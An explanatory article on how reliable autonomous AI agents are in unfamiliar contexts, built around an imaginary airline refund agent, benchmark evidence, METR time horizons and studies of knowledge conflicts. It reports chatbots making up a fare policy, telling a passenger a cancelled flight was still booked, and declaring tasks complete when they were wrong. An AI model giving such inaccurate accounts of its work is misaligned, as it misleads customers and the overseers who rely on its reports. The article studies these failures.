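# Reliability of autonomous AI agents in unfamiliar contexts

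## What an agent has to combine when it works in a new setting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Its reliability in unfamiliar contexts is the degree to which it still works correctly when a job involves facts, rules or surroundings that its training did not cover. This matters most where no person reviews each action before it takes effect, because a mistake then directly affects someone's booking, bank account or database.

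A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, mostly by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. Much of that text leaves a trace in the weights, such as the fact that Paris is in France or that a cheap airline ticket is usually hard to refund. These traces are the model's stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training ends, so later news can reach the model only through its context, which is all the text it can read when it answers.

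Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any software the model can call, such as a database search. The programmer Simon Willison adds that the loop runs to achieve a goal.

*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, keeps no memory between calls, and cannot run the tools it requests. The harness, the software around the model, handles the rest and supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and checks. Some papers call all of this the scaffold. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but it also records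 a broader use in which "harness" means everything other than the model. The broader sense is more useful for judging an agent, because an agent is then a model plus a harness, and any fault must lie in one, the other or the fit between them.

### One refund request

Some airlines' customers already use software of this kind. PYMNTS's *Ryanair’s AI Resolves 80% of Customer Chats Without Humans* reports that Ryanair's handles 120,000 chats a day and resolves 80% of them without a human. Those figures come from a case study by Amazon Web Services, a supplier. The article also reports that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot made up a fare policy.

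An imaginary airline can illustrate what an agent has to combine, and most of its rules can come from a published test. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests customer-service agents with simulated customers, includes a complete written policy for an airline's agent. Under that policy, a customer who has not yet flown any part of a booking may cancel it if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or she has travel insurance that covers her reason for cancelling.

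Now suppose the airline changed the first of these last Friday. Customers now have 48 hours instead of 24, and the airline keeps $40 per passenger on basic economy tickets. The agent's model finished training long before then, so its weights still hold the 24-hour rule.

At 15:00 on Wednesday a customer writes that her plans have changed and she would like her money back. The harness combines the airline's policy, including Friday's change, with descriptions of the tools and the customer's message, and sends this context to the model. The model's first output is a question, because the policy requires a user ID, a reservation ID and a reason for cancelling. The customer gives her user ID but can't find the reservation ID. The model then writes a request for the look-up tool, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. She booked basic economy seats for two passengers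 at 18:00 on Monday, at $210 each, without insurance, and paid by credit card.

Because the model has no memory, the harness sends it the entire record again at every turn, and the record keeps growing. The record of a single refund fits easily in the space available, but the record of a job that lasts for hours may not. When it doesn't fit, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary and can lose details such as the $40 charge.

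The model has to decide which rule applies. From Monday 18:00 to Wednesday 15:00 is 45 hours. The customer gets nothing under the old rule and $340 under the new one ($420 less two $40 charges). The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes a booking. She agrees, the model writes the cancellation request, the harness executes it, and the model tells her to expect $340 on her card within 5 to 7 business days.

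The policy that Barres and colleagues published includes this line: "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". (The API is the connection through which the agent reaches the booking system.) If the agent misreads the rule, it will therefore issue a wrong refund unless somebody builds a check into the harness. The agent's closing message in this exchange also proves little about what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

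### What the new rule demands

To reach $340, the agent had to set aside one piece of stored knowledge and keep using nearly all the rest. It took the booking time, the fare and the new rule from the context. Its weights supplied the method for counting hours across two midnights, the multiplication and subtraction, the meaning of "per passenger", the understanding that the hours are counted from the booking rather than the departure, and the good practice of telling a customer about a deduction before making it. No airline could write all of that into a policy.

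In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) name the two demands and illustrate them by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were located in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must suspend the stored fact that Paris is in France, which they call contextual override, while still recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which they call selective retrieval. A case like this, in which the context contradicts stored knowledge, is a knowledge conflict.

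An agent can fail in two opposite ways. It can ignore the context and rely on what it learned in training, as when the airline's agent refuses a customer who is entitled to $340. It can also apply the context too broadly. Suppose the next customer also holds a basic economy ticket, but the airline cancelled the flight. The $40 charge applies only to the 48-hour window, so an agent that deducts it here is applying the new rule beyond its limits. A builder who responds to the first error by writing "always apply the new refund rule" in capital letters at the top of the instructions may well cause more of the second.

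The airline case is in some ways harder than the one about Paris. The word "if" marks the changed premise in the Paris question, but Friday's amendment is one unmarked line in a long policy. The customer also mentioned no hours or fare class, so the agent had to look up her booking before it could tell that the new rule mattered. The Eiffel Tower question is similar in this respect, because the model can't connect it to the changed premise until it has recalled that the tower is in Paris.

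Real refund rules do change in this way. U.S. regulations treat a flight as cancelled, and the passenger as eligible for a refund, if the flight number has changed since the passenger bought the ticket. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended enforcement of this rule from 5 December 2025, provided that the airline rebooks the passenger on the renumbered flight and the flight runs without a significant change or delay. The suspension expired on 30 June 2026, and the U.S. Department of Transportation extended it for another year on 7 July, according to the law firm note Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection*. A model with training data from before December 2025 would have been trained on the regulation but not the suspension. Looking up the regulation might not reveal the suspension either, because the Department has not changed the regulation's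 wording and is still working on a new definition of a cancelled flight.

An agent can also apply a new rule too early. A federal rule on how airlines classify delays and cancellations was due to start on 19 October 2026, but the Department postponed it to 1 February 2027 and left refund rights unchanged, according to CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back*. An agent relying on the original announcement, whether from its stored knowledge or its document library, would apply the rule from October.

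### Three kinds of unfamiliar material

An agent that copes with a changed rule may still fail on other kinds of novelty. The simplest kind is a new fact, such as the airline starting to fly to an airport that opened this spring or selling a new fare type. Often the new fact doesn't contradict anything, and the agent only has to find it in the context and reason with it as it would with any other fact.

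New rules and procedures require more of the agent because it must carry them out, which involves checking conditions, respecting exceptions and doing things in the right order. The 48-hour window is one example, and a new routine for refunding a group booking in which two of nine travellers have already flown would be another. Some new rules replace an old one that the model has stored, and others have no predecessor.

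The hardest new environment is one whose workings nobody has written down. Suppose an airline changes its booking system, and the documentation for the cancellation tool is incomplete or wrong. The agent then has to learn what the tool does by using it and observing the results.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models learn from the text in front of them, uses four categories that closely fit this division. Domain knowledge corresponds to new facts, and rule systems and procedures correspond to new rules. In the fourth category, the model must extract a pattern or law from experimental data, observations or simulated environments. The paper distinguishes the first three categories, which require deduction (applying a known rule to a case), from the fourth, which requires induction (inferring the rule from cases).

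Even there, the evidence is already in the context when the model starts, so *CL-bench* doesn't test whether the model can gather it. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of interactive, turn-based environments with no instructions or stated objective, so an agent must explore, build a model of how the environment behaves, infer what counts as winning, and then plan and act. The airline's agent at least has a goal, but it can't experiment as freely as a player who presses a button in an unknown game to see what happens, because every experiment on a live booking system affects a real customer's trip.

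A complaint from August 2026 may show this in a deployed agent. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that a passenger asked Delta's AI Concierge to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep her flight home. The assistant replied that the return remained booked, but the refund record she posted covers both flights. The post suggests that a round trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, so canceling one leg means reissuing the ticket, and that somewhere in the process a request to cancel one flight became a request to cancel both. This is one passenger's account and an outsider's guess at the cause. If the guess is right, the agent interpreted the passenger's request correctly but lacked information about how the cancellation tool behaves.

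### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Developers quote this figure more often than any other, but it leaves out much that an airline would want to know.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate. For example, two agents might each handle 1,000 refund requests and get 900 right. Agent A fails on all 100 requests that involve a basic economy ticket and on nothing else. Agent B fails on 100 requests at random, and would probably succeed if given the same request again.

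Once somebody notices A's pattern, the airline's harness can send basic economy requests to human staff and let A handle the other 900. B's requests can't be sorted this way, so either a person reviews all 1,000 decisions or 100 customers get a wrong answer. Two customers with the same ticket and the same story may also get different answers from B.

B is better than A in some respects. Repetition can reduce B's random errors: if B decides each case three times and acts on the majority, its error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, provided the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help A, which gives the same wrong answer each time. A's failures are also easy to miss, since A would get a perfect score in a trial that happened to include no basic economy tickets. And A's accuracy depends on the mix of requests. If the new refund window encourages basic economy customers to cancel, and their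 share of requests rises from 10% to 30%, A's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, while B's stays at 90%.

Reliability includes aspects of an agent's behavior that its average performance doesn't show. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into parts that they can measure separately. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it performs as well when conditions change slightly, such as when a customer asks to "end" something rather than "cancel" it, or a database returns its columns in a different order. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. They also measure safety, narrowly defined as how much harm a failure does, but leave it out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. For example,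 refunding $340 instead of $420 does less harm than cancelling a customer's flight home, but each would count as one failed task.

Agent A could be perfectly consistent and still be of little use if nobody knew which requests it handled badly. A rule change creates this kind of weakness overnight in one class of request. The airline's figures from before Friday come from an agent applying rules that its model had probably met in many versions during training. Whether those figures still hold on Wednesday depends on whether the model reasons as well about new material. If it does, adding the amended policy to the context is most of what the airline has to do, and the old figures remain a fair guide. If some of what looked like reasoning was recall of familiar cases, the figures are too high, mainly for the requests that the change affects, on which the airline has no track record yet. How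 far the airline could then let the agent act unsupervised would depend on how large the shortfall is and whether anyone could tell in advance which customers it would affect.

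## Working out how reliable the agent has to be

An airline that wants 98% of its refund requests to come out right needs an agent that gets far more than 98% of its individual steps right. The refund in the example takes about 20 steps, counting each look-up, each condition in the policy, each calculation and each message. The steps are dependent, because one mistake in choosing the rule or counting the hours spoils the result. If every step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability

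*r*^*H*

that is, *r* multiplied by itself *H* times. At 99% per step, a 20-step refund comes out right 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it comes out right 98% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Failures in 10,000 tasks of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 1,821 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 198 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 20 |

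Whether a success rate is good enough depends on how many requests the agent handles. In a trial of 50 requests, an agent with a 98% success rate makes one mistake on average, which most people would call excellent. At 10,000 requests a day, the same agent leaves 200 customers with the wrong outcome daily.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *r* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to argue that short tests understate progress. An agent with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one with 99.9% has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. On a test with one-step questions, the two would score almost the same.

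It is hard to say what counts as a step. Counting the hours from Monday evening to Wednesday afternoon could be one step or three. Much of the research on long tasks therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

### How METR measures horizons

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is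 the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks it completes.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days. After enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

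The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest in the suite. With few failures on long tasks, the data hardly limit how high the figure could be. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

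On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the review. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, a reliability figure for last winter's model is already a poor guide to how reliable this winter's model is.

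### From a coin flip to a dependable agent

No airline would use an agent that gets half its refunds wrong. Marcus makes a similar objection to METR's headline figures in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50% success rate is not a measure of reliable performance at all. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate, and a builder who wants to use the figures needs some way to convert them to a higher rate.

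Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert an agent's 50% horizon into its chance of success on tasks of other lengths. The conversion assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has succeeded so far is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in minutes of a skilled person's work. The agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the formula for dependent steps, with minutes in place of steps.

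The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, with each further nine dividing the length by about ten. Ord checked the 80% prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data. Its horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

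Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-hazard model much less well. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

Noise may account for part of the gap, since METR had few long tasks. Varying difficulty could account for all of it. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and Ord had noted in a footnote that mixing such tasks would distort the curve. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. On 28-minute tasks, it succeeds at about 52% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy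 ones, which averages to 80%. On tasks of 4 hours 46 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard ones and completes 83% of the easy ones, which averages to 50%. These 80% and 50% horizons almost match those of Opus 4.5, even though the hazard is constant within every task.

METR's data contain plenty of this kind of variation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, but for a different reason. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's hazard appeared to fall as a task went on. If so, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than it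 was in its first minute.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve can't support this conclusion. If the 80% horizon on METR's kind of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could come from falling hazards, from constant hazards that differ between tasks, or from hazards that rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's run-by-run data. For the five strongest models in the older data set, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

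The dispute matters to a builder because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If failures occur at random throughout a task, shorter tasks are less likely to fail. If failures come mostly from particular kinds of task, as with the agent that failed on every basic economy ticket, the builder gains more by identifying those kinds and sending them to staff.

It also leaves the 99% horizon almost unknown. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending METR's curve through the measured 50% and 80% points gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

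Even a well-measured horizon might not apply to an airline. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR says that its times suit a new hire with little background better than an experienced employee. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of agents. It estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The estimates are one analyst's adjustments to two companies' data, and the benchmark horizons are extrapolations rather than measurements, but the gap is so large that an airline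 should not base its expectations on a benchmark from another field.

### Do errors have to compound?

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, each depending on what is already there. LeCun argued that every piece has some chance of being wrong and that the model can't recover from a mistake, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

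The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and independent throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions when they derive their horizon formula. Even if both hold, an exponential decline can be too slow to matter. An agent that makes one error in a million steps would complete 99.998% of 20-step refunds.

The main reply to LeCun concerns the second assumption. An agent sees the result of each action, so it has more chances to notice a mistake than a model writing a single answer. If the airline's agent counts 54 hours instead of 45, it may catch the mistake when it lists the booking details for the customer. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. METR's researchers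 read transcripts of failed runs for their 2025 paper and saw newer models adapt to mistakes, whereas an older GPT-4 had often repeated the failed action.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it can see that something is wrong and has a way to undo it. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong, and it can undo its changes if it has a saved copy of the file. When the airline's booking system accepts a refund that breaks the policy, the agent sees no error and has no way to reverse the refund. LeCun's arithmetic therefore applies in full to steps where the agent can't detect a mistake or can't undo it. Programming errors are often easy to notice, so an agent's long horizon on programming tasks may depend a good deal on repairs that it couldn't make at an airline.

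The first assumption can also fail in a way that makes an agent less reliable than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task so simple that models could go wrong only in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested models from two 2025 families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

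Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the record or to the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more mistakes they put in, the further accuracy fell. They call this tendency of a model to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the record self-conditioning. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone had almost no effect on accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

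They suggest that mistakes lead to more mistakes because training rewards a model for continuing a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more of them. This fits their finding on "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and are trained with rewards for correct results. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up a list of 2,176 words in one turn, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. Large models that answered directly couldn't get beyond six.

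Adding numbers is very different from handling refunds, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and their whole-task score gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. They also read annotated failures from three agent tests that were more realistic, and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgements by hand, on cases where it was debatable whether a step was even correct.

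### The same effect in 2026 models

Later work confirms that errors in the context do harm, but casts doubt on whether thinking fully prevents it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models' performance fell by 10–20% when their context held a failed attempt, even when they first explicitly checked it. Leading models were affected too, though less than small ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.2 being misled by its own earlier answers. These findings may differ from the running-total result because the tasks differ. Sinha and colleagues noticed that their thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers at all, whereas a model with a failed solution to the same problem in its context is likely to build on it. An agent halfway through a refund also has to build on its earlier steps.

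Other experiments suggest that length is not the whole explanation. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models did 6.1 percentage points worse after seeing their own failed program, while a similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not hurt their performance. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a long ledger, and it made no errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added ten to one number in the model's history, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the true count before each message corrected the error within two steps.

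The closest test on models from 2026 measures how well agents recover from a real mistake, though it doesn't repeat the running total. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools and entering one in each square. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue with the record and grid unchanged. They scored the next two or three squares that were still empty or wrong.

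The new models got 50% of those squares right. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, against 51% for a note of the same length with no information. Rewriting the record to look as though the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered it to 44%. There was no comparison with an error-free run, so the experiment can't show how much the mistake itself hurt. Most continuations used all 24 steps they were allowed, and a higher limit might have led to more repairs. The results still show that recent models often fail to recover from an error, and that recovery depends heavily on whether the agent is told about it.

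Agents often fail to catch their own mistakes. In the 1,350 original runs, agents declared the job done 1,074 times, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed. A builder who assumes that an agent will catch its mistakes should have evidence that it does so on the task in question. Without that evidence, the dependent-steps formula gives a reasonable first estimate, though it may be too optimistic because of self-conditioning.

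### Setting the target

The airline can set a reliability target by starting with what a failure costs and working back to how reliable each step must be. The prices below are invented, and an airline would use its own.

1. Price the failures. Refunding $420 instead of $340 loses the airline $80, and wrongly refusing a customer $340 leads to a complaint and perhaps a disputed card payment. Say that an ordinary failure costs $100 on average, including the harm to the customer.

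2. Find the break-even rate. If the agent saves $5 per request compared with staff, it pays for itself as long as it fails on no more than 5% of requests beyond those that staff would also get wrong. At 10,000 requests a day and 98% success, it saves $50,000 and causes $20,000 of damage.

3. Set the daily number of failures that the airline will accept. Break-even is a minimum, and 200 wronged customers a day may be too many for a complaints team or a regulator. If the team can put right 20 cases a day, the target is 99.8%.

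4. Divide the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. For small rates this is a close approximation to the exact formula. A limit of 0.2% over 20 steps leaves 0.01% per step, or one error in 10,000. If tests show that the agent reliably catches mistakes in 15 of the steps, the other five can share the allowance, at 0.04% each.

5. Give severe failures a target of their own. If the airline will accept one wrongly cancelled flight home per month, that is one in 300,000 requests, or 99.9997% success. Published horizons offer no support for expecting this from a model alone, so the airline should plan on a software check or a person's approval before any such cancellation.

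6. Apply the target to each class of request as well as to the total. Suppose last Friday's rule affects 500 requests a day. An agent with 98% success overall could be making all of its 200 mistakes there, which would mean that it gets only 60% of the affected requests right.

The airline also has to be able to test whether the agent meets the target. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the agent is 99.8% reliable therefore takes about 1,500 trials without a failure, including enough requests under the new rule to measure reliability on those requests. Showing that it fails at most once in 300,000 requests would take about 900,000 such trials.

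## Testing whether the model combines what it knows with what it is told

Before the airline runs 1,500 trials of the whole agent, it can check with much less work whether the model can handle Friday's rule change at all. Without using any tools or live bookings, someone puts the amended policy and a sample booking into the model's context, asks what refund the customer should get, and compares the answer with the correct one.

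Yamin and colleagues call the two opposite errors context-ignoring and context-overfitting. An agent that refuses the $340 refund under the old rule is ignoring the context. An agent overfits when it applies a new rule too widely, or when it follows the context so closely that it fails to use stored knowledge it needs. Suppose the airline adds a rule that refunds all flights to the Azores this month, and a customer's booking shows only the airport code PDL. The rule applies because PDL is an airport in the Azores. The model almost certainly learned this in training, but if it only looks for the word "Azores" in the booking, it will refuse the refund. Because both errors can lead to a wrongly refused refund, counting wrong refund decisions wouldn't show which error the model makes.

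### Four kinds of context

The question about Paris being in Italy illustrates what Yamin and colleagues wanted to measure, but they tested commercial models on causes and effects. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about whether some event causes a further one. To answer correctly, the model usually had to combine the causal link in the prompt with one it already knew. Guessing would score 50%.

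They sorted the prompts by how the given link relates to what the model has already learned. The accuracy figures below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and GPT-5 (Thinking). Neither had extra training for the test.

| The context | Link in the prompt | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforces stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
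| adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and near 100% for GPT-5 |

GPT-4o still did poorly on the contradicting questions when asked to think step by step, and so did GPT-5 with its built-in reasoning. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a weaker form of the same cause explains the middling scores on added information, since a model is probably slightly biased against the idea that rain makes children eat vegetables.

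If the context always called for the opposite answer to the model's stored knowledge, a model that consistently ignored the context would score 0%, not near 50%. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as oscillating between the two sources, so an airline would find the errors hard to predict.

### Real question or hypothetical one?

Some of these questions have more than one defensible answer. The prompts open with "Assume that" but then ask, in the present tense, whether one event "logically" causes another. The Paris question is clearly hypothetical because it asks where the tower *would* stand. A model that takes the rain question to be about real rain and cacti has arguably answered what it was asked. The step-by-step prompt makes this reading easier because it omits "Given this statement", which ties the question to the premise in the direct prompt.

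It is also unclear how much else the premise changes. The scoring treats the new link as a replacement for the old one, so rain leads to deserts and deserts lead to cacti. But someone could accept that rain expands deserts and still think that heavy rain rots cacti.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. It treats such questions as having several valid answers and grades the chain of causes in each answer instead of the conclusion. The researchers kept only 36% of the 611 questions they collected, partly because many lacked a clear premise. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100, with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as the grader. The score combines two ratings, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. Even though the scoring allowed for several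 valid answers, the models sometimes drifted back to real-world assumptions partway through an answer.

The near-50% result is therefore good evidence that the two models didn't reliably adopt a premise they had reason to doubt, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have adopted it. A policy amendment can avoid both ambiguities. "From Friday, a 48-hour window replaces the 24-hour window" makes clear that the new rule is real and that the old one no longer applies. If an airline merely adds a line about 48 hours somewhere in the policy, both ambiguities remain.

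### What extra training did

Yamin and colleagues then tried to teach the skill by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They gave GPT-4o 160 examples with worked explanations, as OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5. Accuracy rose to about 90% on added information but barely changed on contradicting information. Fine-tuning also helped GPT-4o with irrelevant premises but made Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, worse at handling them.

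Commercial models are hard to test on this question because their developers also train them to stick to established facts, which might explain the resistance to false premises on its own. Yamin and colleagues therefore trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) from scratch on an invented world, a random network of entities joined by relations, with a single symbol for each. The training data included every individual link and some of the conclusions that follow from joining two links. Training continued until the model could draw such conclusions where the data had not included them.

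The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions with one altered link, split equally between three cases. An everyday example of the first case is asking what language people would speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain. The premise changes the first link, and the model must recall the second, that people in Spain speak Spanish. In the second case, which includes the Eiffel Tower question, the model must recall the first link and the premise changes the second. In the third case, the model should ignore the premise, as when it is asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York were in Canada.

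The small models soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever place the premise named. This gives the correct answer, "Italy", to the Eiffel Tower question, but the wrong answer, "Canada", to the third question. The models never became good at that third kind of question, although it made up a third of their fine-tuning examples, because they had learned to use a premise without learning when to use it. In a control experiment, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write out both links of an ordinary conclusion. Accuracy reached 100%, which showed that fine-tuning itself had not erased the models' knowledge. Mixing altered-link questions into the original training worked far better, with accuracy approaching 100% even on the weakest of the three cases, but an airline that rents a finished model can't change how it was originally trained.

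The small models relied too heavily on the context, and the commercial models on stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the commercial models' training in factual accuracy, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. The shortcut is the more useful finding for the airline, because a model fine-tuned on last Friday's rule could get every affected request right by applying a 48-hour window and a $40 charge to all requests, including those the rule doesn't affect.

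### Why other tests find the opposite

In many tests, models from 2026 almost always follow a document that contradicts what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question came after one sentence asserting a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the model had already answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation, and the sentence was then presented as a new source that disagreed. A further experiment, on 100 of the questions, warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the document's wrong answer.

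| Model | Document alone | After answering from memory | Instruction to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
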